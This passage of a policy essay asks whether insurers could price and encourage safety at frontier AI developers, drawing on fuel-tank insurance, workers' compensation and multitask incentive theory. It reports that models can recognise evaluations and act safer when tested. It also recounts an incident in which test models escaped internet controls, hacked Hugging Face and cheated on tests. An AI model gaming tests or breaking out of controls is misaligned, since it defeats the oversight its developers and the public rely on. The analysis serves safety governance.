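|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks. But Michigan's annual rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. With about 26,000 sites in Michigan, that is around 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At $125,000 per cleanup, the savings came to about $400 million.

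The size of the benefit depends on what would have happened in Michigan without the change. The 3,200 figure assumes that Michigan's rate would have fallen by the same number of leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's. But Michigan started with more leaks, so it may have had more room to improve. If its rate had instead fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50, and private insurance would account for about 2,000 avoided leaks. That would still be roughly a quarter fewer leaks than expected.

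About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from greater care at stations that stayed open throughout, which got rid of old tanks faster than comparable stations in the other states. The other half came from stations that closed. Michigan did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois, but the ones that closed had leaked more often.

### What else could explain the fall in leaks?

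Owners reported most of these leaks themselves, and a privately insured owner has some reason not to, because reporting a leak means paying a deductible of perhaps $5,000 or $10,000 and then higher premiums. Yin and colleagues think large-scale concealment is unlikely. Failing to report a suspected leak could bring a fine of $11,000 a day, inspectors visited 30 to 40 percent of sites in Michigan and Illinois each year, and anyone buying a filling station would normally test the soil. Federal officials also told them there was no evidence that reporting differed between the two systems. But when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later reviewed tank insurance, one insurer told it that some owners tried to clean up leaks on their own until the costs became unmanageable. EPA (2011) gives no figure for how often this happened.

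The old fund may also have inflated Michigan's count of reported leaks before 1995. According to the Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board's *The Report* (2013), the fund warned owners in 1992 that it would stop accepting claims after 90 days, although it went on accepting them. Owners who feared that the money would run out had a reason to look for old leaks and report them quickly. That would have raised the count in the early 1990s and left fewer leaks to find later. Yin and colleagues left 1995 out of their comparison and found that no single year produced the result, so a last-minute rush is less likely to explain the whole fall.

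Michigan also rewrote its cleanup law in 1995 and 1996. According to the advisory board, the state began to base liability on who had caused the contamination and cleanup standards on the risk at each site. These changes mainly affected what happened after a leak, but they could have influenced how owners looked for leaks and what they reported. With only one state switching to private insurance, the effect of insurance is hard to separate from anything else that happened there at the same time. Yin and colleagues wanted others to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

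Another complication is that private insurance covered less than the state fund had. EPA examined 25 private policies and found that 22 excluded losses caused by breaking environmental law. Many also excluded leaks that had begun before a set date. One policy covered tanks installed in 1988 only for leaks that started after March 2004. A 2009 Michigan survey gives some idea of the consequences, although only 62 of 556 owners replied. Of the 20 who described the outcome of a claim, 10 said the insurer paid in full, 7 said it paid nothing, and 3 said it refused part of the claim.

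The state funds were more forgiving. An EPA official told Yin and colleagues that funds seldom refused to pay owners who had broken the technical rules, because cleaning up the site mattered more to the state than punishing the owner. So when Michigan switched, owners faced both premiums that varied with risk and a greater chance of paying for a leak themselves. In the earlier formula, t went up and q went down. Both changes encourage care, but nobody knows how much of the improvement came from each.

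I still find the study persuasive. The new prices rewarded replacing old tanks, and Michigan's continuing stations did this more than stations elsewhere. *Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?* helps explain why insurance might have worked better than fines or inspections. Small firms could escape large fines by going bankrupt, and regulators had too few staff to check that every firm followed the rules. An insurer collected its premium before anything leaked and could charge more for a bad tank without proving that its owner had done anything wrong.

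Better prevention did not make private insurance popular. Michigan's advisory board concluded in 2013 that insurance was not the best way to provide "predictable, reliable protection" from leaks and recommended a new state fund. Several of its nine members came from the fuel industry, which stood to gain from a subsidy, though one represented an environmental group. The board focused on whether money would be available for cleanups, and its report did not compare leak rates under the two systems. According to an analysis published by the Michigan Legislature, the state set up a new cleanup fund from the end of 2014, financed by the first $20 million of fuel fees each year. A government choosing rules for AI insurance could face the same conflict, since refusing claims from careless customers encourages care but may leave victims waiting for money.

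### Accidents at work

Workers' compensation pays employees who are hurt at work, whether or not the employer was at fault. American employers generally have to insure against the cost, and insurers adjust many employers' premiums according to their past claims, a practice called experience rating. A factory where workers are often injured pays more than a similar factory with few injuries.

Workers may report more sprains and bad backs when compensation becomes more generous, so studies of workplace safety are more reliable when they count deaths, which are harder to exaggerate. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi compared death rates across American workplaces with different levels of compensation and estimated that, without workers' compensation, deaths would have been at least a fifth higher. Higher compensation raises employers' premiums, which gives them more reason to prevent accidents.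 States with generous compensation may also differ in other ways that affect safety, so the estimate is less reliable than one based on a sudden change in the law.

Legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue report in an article for the Cato Institute that experience rating has improved safety most clearly at larger firms. An employer with 20,000 workers has enough injuries in a year for its record to show how safe it is. A bakery with five workers may go ten years without an injury by luck, so its insurer has to rely mostly on the average for bakeries, and the owner keeps little of the benefit from making the bakery safer. Insurers would have the same problem with the worst AI accidents, which are too rare for even a large frontier developer's record to show how careful it is.

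### Do insurers act as regulators?

Ben-Shahar and Logue cite workers' compensation as part of a broader argument that insurance can reduce moral hazard. Once an insurer has collected its premium, every accident it prevents saves it money. It can offer discounts for precautions, inspect the customer's premises, teach the customer to avoid accidents and refuse to pay if the customer lied on the application. An insurer that finds a cheap way to prevent losses can charge less than its rivals, so it should win customers from them.

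The insurer may also know more than its customer about how much a precaution reduces risk. A homeowner knows whether the house has sprinklers, but probably not how much they reduce the chance of a serious fire. An insurer with records from a million houses can estimate that and offer a discount based on it. The homeowner can then decide whether the discount justifies the cost of installing sprinklers. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare insurance prices to a tax on risky behaviour, and they think insurers can often set them better than a government, because insurers have more data and lose money when they are wrong.

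Insurers can encourage precautions that mostly help other people. A hidden tracking device makes a stolen car easier to find, and thieves who cannot tell which cars have one may steal fewer cars. The owner who buys the device gets only part of this benefit, but an insurer covering many cars gets more of it and may offer a 20 percent discount. Safety research at one AI developer could similarly benefit the others, and an insurer that covered several of them would have some reason to pay for it.

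Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz challenged this view in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) summarises the sceptics' examples, in which insurers failed to control moral hazard, failed to work together on safety, or underpriced risks to win customers. Some encouraged customers to complete checklists or hide information to avoid liability, without making anyone safer.

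Both sides have plenty of examples, partly because the examples come from different kinds of insurance. Trout says nobody disputes that insurance sometimes reduces harm, and that the disagreement is over how often, by how much and under what conditions. It is easy to show that an insurer inspected a factory or paid for a crash test, but insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh the carelessness that the cover causes.

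The Michigan study finds that insurance that charges for risk leads to fewer leaks than insurance that doesn't, but it doesn't compare either with having no insurance. Uninsured stations might have been more careful still, or they might have saved money on maintenance and gone bankrupt when a tank leaked. Compulsory car insurance laws do allow a comparison between insured and uninsured people, and on balance the evidence weakly suggests that insurance causes more deaths. I think the sceptics are right that an insurer's active involvement doesn't prove that its customers are safer. But the fuel tanks are a strong example of insurers reducing losses when they can see the main cause and charge for it.

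Trout argues that insurance can help most where companies would otherwise take too little care. If a company is judgment-proof, for example, an insurer that demanded precautions might make it more careful than it would be without insurance. Companies have more reason to prevent accidents that hurt their customers, who may stop buying. Trout therefore expects insurance to do more to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders than to prevent product defects, if insurers can control moral hazard. Trout doesn't expect the ordinary insurance market to produce these benefits for frontier AI without government intervention. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and could benefit from laws requiring it, though the company did not fund the research.

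### How frontier developers compare

Michigan had roughly 1,700 reported leaks a year at its tank sites before it changed its system. Insurers could learn from experience which tanks failed, and engineers already understood why. Tanks more than 20 years old or of unknown age accounted for 64 percent of leaks in one Michigan study. An insurer could ask for a tank's age and material on a form and expect the answers to remain a good guide to the risk for years.

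Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and none has yet caused a catastrophe, so it is hard to judge either a single developer or a whole insurance scheme by its accident record. Suppose five developers each had a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe every year. The chance of no catastrophe in eight years, the period for which Yin and colleagues followed Michigan after the switch, would be 45 percent. If a new insurance scheme halved the risk, that chance would rise to 67 percent. Eight years without a catastrophe would therefore give a government very little evidence about whether its scheme had worked, and even one catastrophe would not prove that it had failed.

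For smaller, more frequent claims, insurers may eventually have enough data to charge careful developers less, as they do with large employers. But a developer with few defamation claims is not necessarily good at preventing a model from helping someone make a weapon, just as an oil refinery with few minor injuries is not necessarily good at preventing explosions.

Other people also did much of the measuring for Michigan's insurers, because the law required leak detectors, reports within a day and an inspection whenever an owner removed a tank. In Ben-Shahar and Logue's example, a homeowner knows more about the home's sprinklers and the insurer knows more about fires. A frontier developer, by contrast, knows more than its insurer about its precautions and probably also about how its models fail. An insurer that wanted to base the developer's premium on risk would have to start with evidence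 from the developer, its regulators or outside testers.

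## What can an insurer see of a frontier developer's safety effort?

A frontier developer's care is harder to record on an insurance form than the age and material of a fuel tank. It includes the money, staff and computing power devoted to safety, as well as testing, security, rules for the company's own use of its models, monitoring after release and decisions to delay. Most of this leaves records, but the company holds them, and outsiders tend to see them late, in summary or not at all.

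To earn a discount, care must be visible or provable, and it must also be hard for a careless developer to fake. The table gives a rough assessment of each kind of care as of December 2026.

| Kind of care | Who outside can see it, and when | Could a policy condition depend on it? | How a careless developer could stage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety spending and staff | Evaluators with internal access; the public gets general statements | Total spending, yes; whether it went on safety, hardly | Easily, by relabelling product work |
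| Computing power for safety work | Evaluators with internal access | Yes, if an auditor can read the usage logs and the policy defines what counts | Fairly easily, by relabelling |
| Quality of evaluations | Everyone sees published results, usually at release; a few evaluators see the evidence | That a named test took place, yes; that it was a good test, no | Easily, by choosing tests the model will pass |
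| Security of model weights | Hired testers, at any time; a theft may never come to light | Named controls, yes; resistance to a skilled attacker, only partly | With some effort, by protecting only the systems that testers visit |
| Safeguards on internal use | Evaluators with internal access; everyone else after an incident | Yes, for specific rules that leave logs | By leaving some systems off the list |
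| Monitoring after release | Anyone can probe the product; only the developer sees most misuse | Response times, yes; what the monitoring misses, no | By recording few incidents |
| Delaying or withholding a model | Everyone, once the developer announces it; otherwise almost nobody | A ban on starting before a set date, yes; a promise to wait until it is safe, no | By announcing a pause that was due anyway |

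### Money, staff and computing power

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he gave no figure. A company's accounts would not supply one either, because American accounting rules require only a total for research spending, not a separate figure for safety.

Even an exact count of safety staff would be hard for an insurer to use. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may also be making it better at following instructions, which customers pay for. If an insurer offered a discount for 50 more safety staff, a developer could reclassify 50 existing employees. Payroll records would show that those people were employed, but not that their work had changed or that managers listened to them.

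Computing power is easier to track. Software logs which job used which chips and for how long, so an auditor could check whether a developer had given, say, 5 percent of its computing power to safety work. The developer would still help decide which jobs counted as safety work. It might also refuse to share the logs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), for example, lists compute and training information as too commercially sensitive to publish.

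### What developers publish

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes how they tested it and what they found. Some also publish risk reports, in which they argue at greater length that their models pose little danger. An underwriter can read these for free, but the developer decides what goes into them.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. METR (2026) concluded that one report, from February 2026, had a section on the risks of models automating AI research that did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of problems with its sample size, questions and framing. In an updated review, METR noted that the section also relied substantially on evidence that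 the public could not see, including internal tests and signs of acceleration that Anthropic monitored itself.

Public and private versions of a report can differ in emphasis. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was defensible, but an insurer that had agreed to raise the premium when the speedup reached two would have needed the private version to know how close the developer was to that threshold.

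In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold would be a natural trigger for a new premium, yet two well-informed parties did not agree on whether the models had reached it.

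Two public indices try to compare companies. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers published that December, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score was about 40, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. The researchers found companies especially secretive about training data, computing power and what happens after release. That same month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an AI Safety Index that gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and five other companies grades in the D range.

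An underwriter could use these scores to decide which questions to ask, but they would be a poor basis for setting a premium. The transparency index measures disclosure, so a developer can score well by openly describing a weak safety programme. The safety index comes closer to measuring care, but its graders work mostly from public documents and companies' survey answers. Neither index shows how much a better score reduces expected claims, which an insurer would need to know to set a discount.

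### What outside evaluators see

A few outsiders now see far more than the public does. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company provided six METR staff with equipment and desks in its offices and kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

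METR had already spent much of that autumn studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

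That is about half a year of one person's work on a single question, done with the developer's cooperation and without a fee. An underwriter would have similar questions about testing, security and internal monitoring, and would have to ask them again as the company changed. The AI policies now on sale pay at most $50 million, and their premiums may not cover inspections on that scale.

Reading METR's published work is cheaper, but much of the evidence is missing from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers advance faster. An insurer could ask to see the full version in confidence, but Anthropic might hesitate if the insurer also covered OpenAI or had to share the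 details with reinsurers.

For an earlier project, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, along with information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR acknowledged that any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. It also acknowledged that it pushed back on relatively few redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't important to its main assessment.

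METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety. That may have been a sensible concession to get four competitors to take part, but an insurer would need such comparisons to charge the most careful company less.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which METR lists as a partner, also tests some frontier models, but it works for the British government and has no duty to help insurers. Evaluators are also short of capacity. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a METR statement that describes independent organisations as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to build tests fast enough.

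### Tests that a model can recognise

Even if an insurer can afford good evaluators and the developer lets them in, the evaluators' results could be misleading if the model can detect that they are testing it. The model may then behave more safely during the evaluation than it does in ordinary use.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to tell conversations taken from tests apart from those taken from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Much more capable models have come out since. Good test results are harder to trust when a model can recognise the test, even though recognising it does not mean the model will behave better.

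METR (2026) met the same problem when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR had access to the unredacted version and found that the report generally presented the evidence clearly. But according to a summary by PulseAugur, METR was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the assessment of its alignment.

The earlier evaluation programme, which costs $6 million and halves an expected harm of $20 million, shows what this could do to a premium. Suppose the insurer cannot see the programme and relies on a single test of the finished model. It starts out thinking the developer equally likely to have run the programme or not. A model that has been through the programme passes 95 percent of the time, and one that hasn't passes 10 percent of the time. (These rates are invented.)

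A fair premium would then be about $11.0 million after a pass and $19.5 million after a failure. Running the programme raises the chance of a pass by 85 percentage points, so it lowers the developer's average premium by about $7.2 million. That is more than the programme costs, so the developer runs it.

Now suppose that unsafe models learn to recognise the test and behave well during it, so that they pass 60 percent of the time. A pass is then weaker evidence of safety, and the fair premium after a pass rises to $13.9 million, compared with $18.9 million after a failure. The programme now raises the chance of a pass by only 35 percentage points and saves the developer about $1.8 million in premiums on average. Premium responsiveness drops from 0.72 to 0.18, and the developer no longer buys the programme, although it prevents as much harm as before.

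Evaluators can partly guard against a model underperforming on purpose by reading its reasoning. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI system to review that reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not doing this. It also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about how the company had trained and handled the model. The answers increased METR's confidence in its results, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). An insurer using such a test would therefore rely partly on the developer's word, though it could make a false answer grounds for refusing a claim.

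Testing is also becoming harder for reasons unrelated to deception. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new results that METR published in November 2026. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long people take to do it. As models manage longer tasks, METR needs tasks that would take a person much longer, and these cost more to write and to try out on people.

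Some important work cannot be graded against an answer key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one such task, in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. For now, then, an insurer could not rely on an AI system to write the tests that METR lacks the staff to write.

Results also go out of date. METR's original measurements suggested that the length of task a model could complete doubled about every four months. At that rate, the best model at the end of a one-year policy could complete tasks eight times as long as those completed by the model the insurer assessed at the start.

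### Security and monitoring

Security is the part of a developer's safety effort that most resembles what cyber insurers already check. An insurer can ask for login records and hire people to try to break into the developer's systems. For a frontier developer, the main concern is theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

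An insurer can easily write ordinary security controls into a policy, but not resistance to a foreign intelligence service. If a hired team fails to break in after two weeks, that doesn't show that a more capable or patient attacker would fail. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice the theft. According to the METR statement quoted by Haggstrom, developers' security probably isn't good enough to stop adversaries from stealing dangerous models. If that is true of every developer, a long record without a known theft gives an insurer little reassurance about any of them.

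After a model's release, anyone can look for ways around its safeguards, but only the developer sees most of the misuse, how often its filters miss something and how quickly its staff respond. A low incident count could mean that few incidents happened or that nobody looked carefully.

Developers also have reasons to keep incidents quiet. In November 2026 a White House task force recommended that agencies limit regulatory liability for at least a year, because fear of penalties could discourage companies from sharing information. A month earlier, the same task force had warned developers that they had to report security incidents (Eastland 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). An insurer that raised the premium after every reported near miss would also discourage reporting.

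### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. The models got around controls that should have kept them off the internet, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported to the insurance trade that week that OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards to find out what they could do. Many of the models were trying to cheat by finding answers to the test online.

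An underwriter renewing OpenAI's liability policy on 1 July could have known the general danger. METR had concluded from its work with the four companies that their internal AI agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. But that finding covered the four companies as a group, so the underwriter could not have learned from it where OpenAI's own defences were weak.

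Asking OpenAI whether it monitored its models internally might not have helped the underwriter much. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was already monitoring its models' reasoning in many of its largest training runs and in a significant majority of its internal use of coding agents, so OpenAI could honestly have answered "mostly." But the monitoring did not cover the tests that went wrong. To find that gap, the underwriter would have had to ask for a list of everything OpenAI ran without monitoring.

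Testing OpenAI's products would have given the wrong impression. The model mainly responsible was for internal research only, so no customer could try it. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during the same kind of test, and the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A red team, which attacks a system on purpose to find failures, would therefore have studied a much safer arrangement if it had worked through the public product.

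In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent communicating in ways it shouldn't and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related problem in early July did not understand the significance of this, and the company restarted the tests. Even if those leaders had answered an insurer's questions frankly, the insurer might have learned nothing, because managers can't disclose warnings that their staff haven't managed to convey to them.

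Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. A security alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July. OpenAI connected its models to the intrusion the next day and told the public on 21 July. Without someone inside the company, the underwriter would have learned of OpenAI's role when the public did, about eight weeks after the first warning signs.

Care was much easier to see afterwards. OpenAI reconstructed the events in detail and published a technical report in August, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published a separate investigation. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. (OpenAI made that estimate with the benefit of hindsight, so it may be generous.)

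It can be enough for an insurer to observe care only after an accident if, as in Shavell's analysis, it may refuse to pay a customer who skipped an agreed precaution. OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning for all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. An insurer could copy that rule into a policy almost word for word and ask for the logs after a claim. Safeguards on internal use may therefore be among the easier precautions to put in a contract, even though outsiders rarely see them in advance. But the insurer has to know which rule to write, and in June 2026 that would have meant identifying a gap that OpenAI's own leaders had overlooked.

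### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of building a model, in which it learns from very large amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted better security for its weights and better alignment before it trained the next generation. No incident prompted the decision, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reported.

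An insurer with access to Anthropic's computing logs could check fairly easily that no large pretraining run began before January. METR's staff inside the company might also be able to confirm this. A policy could make this a condition by setting a date and defining a large run.

An insurer would find it harder to establish whether the run would otherwise have begun in November. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could distinguish the delay from a natural break, in which Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and was moving on to later stages of their training anyway. The insurer would need plans or chip reservations dated before the decision. Those could be convincing, but a company that expected a discount for delays would have reason to write ambitious schedules and then miss them.

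Another reader replied that a fake pause would be so outrageous that someone at Anthropic would expose it. The company had listed on the stock market less than two weeks earlier, which adds some weight to this, since American securities law lets investors sue over false statements that matter to the share price. The claim of "at least six weeks" is specific enough to be disproved, but Amodei (2026) also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, which would be much harder to disprove.

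Amodei also wrote in the announcement that the next generation required a higher standard of security and alignment than Anthropic had at the time. An underwriter would want to know that, and companies don't usually volunteer it. But an insurer that renewed Anthropic's policy at the start of November would have done so before the announcement came out.

The insurer would then have to judge how much the delay reduced risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model to estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low. By the same modelling, Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research would have a larger effect if the company kept it up, delaying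 full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

Lifland's estimate concerns the pace of AI progress, though, and most of the benefit to an insurer would come from what Anthropic did with the six weeks. The delay could have been worth a great deal if its engineers closed a serious security hole, but it was worth little if they found that the work needed six months and trained the model in January anyway. An insurer can verify the length of the delay most easily, although that may be the least useful information for setting a price.

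### Could insurers manage with what they can see?

Trout (2026) is more optimistic. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* argues that complaints about missing accident data are misleading, because every new risk lacks a history of losses. Data on AI risk should be easier to get than data on the first nuclear power plants was. Nobody could cheaply push a working reactor towards failure to test it, but a red team can attack a live AI system thousands of times. Even so, by the 1970s nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 per reactor per year of operation, while a government report at the time put it at one in 20,000. The insurers' estimate turned out to be the right order of magnitude.

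The comparison is a fair reason to think insurers can set a price without waiting for a catastrophe. It works best for products that a developer sells, because a red team can study the same system customers use, and less well for internal models, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Trout also accepts that the technology changes quickly and that insurers could continue to know much less than developers.

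The nuclear estimate was also an average across the industry, and an insurer can get an average right without being able to tell which plants are better run. Trout makes a similar point about cyber insurance, which is profitable even though insurers price it largely on rough proxies such as a company's size and sector. Such premiums can keep an insurer solvent, but Trout acknowledges that insurers who price this way give up a key tool for encouraging precautions.

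In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes that insurers base premiums on three things they can observe before any loss: the computing power used to train a model, the model's evaluations, and how widely the developer deploys it. The insurer would reassess the premium after a new frontier training run or a decision to let anyone download the weights. Insurers could hire the same specialists that developers and governments use, and an insurer, unlike an auditor paid by the developer, would lose money if it were too lenient.

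Training compute and deployment mostly indicate how much harm a model could do. Two developers could train equally large models and release them to equally many people, one after months of careful testing and the other after a week. Evaluations are the only one of Weil's three measures that could distinguish the two developers, so the discount for care would depend on tests that models may recognise as such and that evaluators are struggling to keep up to date.

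Weil responds that the insurer charges more where the evidence is unclear, and that the surcharge acts as a tax on opacity. A careful developer then has a reason to open its records, because it will look better than the insurer feared. Once the most careful developer has done so, the insurer will think worse of those that haven't, which gives the next most careful developer a reason to follow.

Insurers could learn about much of a developer's hidden safety effort through disclosure, provided the developer can prove what it discloses. A developer could show an insurer the logs of its internal monitoring and pay a lower premium as a result. It would struggle to prove that its managers would cancel a profitable launch if the safety team objected, because a careless rival could make the same promise. The insurer would charge both developers more for that uncertainty, and neither could lower the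 surcharge by becoming more willing to cancel.

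## Do premiums that reward visible measures crowd out hidden safety work?

If an insurer can read a developer's monitoring logs but cannot tell whether managers would cancel a risky launch, it can offer a discount only for the monitoring. That discount leaves much of the developer's safety effort unrewarded and may also reduce it. If the same engineers could either build monitoring systems or study why models misbehave, the discount gives the developer a reason to move them from the research to monitoring.

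### When only one task earns a reward

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduced this problem with a dispute over schoolteachers' pay. Supporters of performance pay wanted to reward teachers whose pupils did well in standardised tests. Opponents expected those teachers to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests didn't measure. (Some might also cheat. In 1989 a geography teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.)

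Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right if both kinds of teaching draw on the same limited time and energy. Suppose a test measures effort on basic skills, with some error, and nothing measures effort on thinking skills. The school pays a teacher α for each point of measured results. The best α is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills, respectively. C₁₂ is how much harder extra effort on one task makes it to add effort to the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder as the teacher puts more effort into it. In the denominator, r is the teacher's dislike of risk and σ² is the size of the test's errors, so the reward should be smaller when the test is noisy.

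If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive, and the school has to subtract the value of the thinking lessons that the reward displaces. When that loss is larger than B₁, the school should pay nothing for test results, however accurate the test. If the tasks support each other, C₁₂ is negative, and the school should pay more for test results because it adds the value of the better thinking lessons that come with them.

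The same reasoning may explain why contracts for remodelling a house seldom penalise delay, even though homeowners can easily observe it. A builder hurrying to meet a deadline might neglect details that the homeowner cannot easily check. Commercial buyers can specify and inspect quality more easily, and their contracts often do penalise delay. But a fixed fee works for the homeowner only if the builder will do decent work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will, up to a point, because they get some satisfaction from their jobs. The effect of a premium discount depends heavily on whether a fully insured AI developer has a similar motive.

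### A $4 million choice

Suppose a frontier developer has one team of specialists whose time over the next few months costs $4 million. The team could install a certified security control that cuts expected harm to outsiders by $5 million. Or it could research how the developer's models fail, which would cut expected harm by $9 million, but no insurer can verify that work. The developer cannot hire a second team in time to do both.

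| Arrangement | Developer's gain from the control | Developer's gain from the research | What the team does | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $1m | $5m | Research | $9m |
| Full cover, $5m credit for the control | $1m | −$4m | Control | $5m |
| Full cover, flat premium | −$4m | −$4m | Neither | $0 |

After subtracting the cost of the team, the credit leaves society $1 million better off than a flat premium would, but $4 million worse off than if the developer had no insurance. These figures exclude the benefit of spreading risk. Premium responsiveness is 1 for the control and 0 for the research, so a single average for the developer would be misleading.

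Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a similar argument by the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz for subsidising home fire extinguishers. Homeowners with fire insurance have too little reason to take precautions against fire. Although a government can't pay them to watch the stove, it can help them buy an extinguisher.

In the table, though, the credit doesn't crowd out research, because a developer with full cover and a flat premium wouldn't have done any. Crowding out can happen only if the developer has another reason to do research. Suppose an accident would also cost the developer business worth half the harm, and no policy covers that loss. The research now saves the developer $4.5 million in lost business, and the control saves it $2.5 million. With a flat premium, the developer chooses the research, because $4.5 million is more than the team costs. With the credit, the developer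 gains $7.5 million from the control, so it switches. The credit therefore reduces the harm prevented from $9 million to $5 million.

An insurer that understood this would not offer the credit. If expected harm starts at $20 million, a developer that installs the control will cost the insurer $15 million on average, while one that doesn't will do the research and cost $11 million. The insurer should therefore charge more to the developer that installs the control. An insurer will offer the credit by mistake if it estimates the control's effect assuming the developer changes nothing else. A credit of less than $2 million would do no harm in this example, since the developer would still choose the research.

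The example also depends on the team being scarce. A company that has raised billions of dollars can pay for both projects, so a lack of money should seldom force it to choose between them. Experienced safety researchers are harder to find, and time is short in the last few weeks before a release.

Visible and hidden work can also complement each other. Suppose the control records everything the developer's AI agents do, and the developer has enough staff to study those records too. The study would cost $4 million if researchers had to collect the records first, but only $1.5 million once the control is running. The study would save the developer $2 million in uninsured losses, while the control itself would save it nothing apart from the credit. The developer would do neither without the credit, but with the credit it would install the control, which would make the study worth doing too.

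### What cyber insurers rewarded

Insurers have tried to reward computer security since the 1990s. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience through Insurance* (Mauro and Grossman, 2025), a report funded by the cyber insurer Coalition, describes a policy that AIG underwrote in April 1997. The policy covered up to $250,000 in legal costs and settlements. The standard premium was $2,500 a year, but a customer whose website had passed an audit by the National Computer Security Association paid $1,875.

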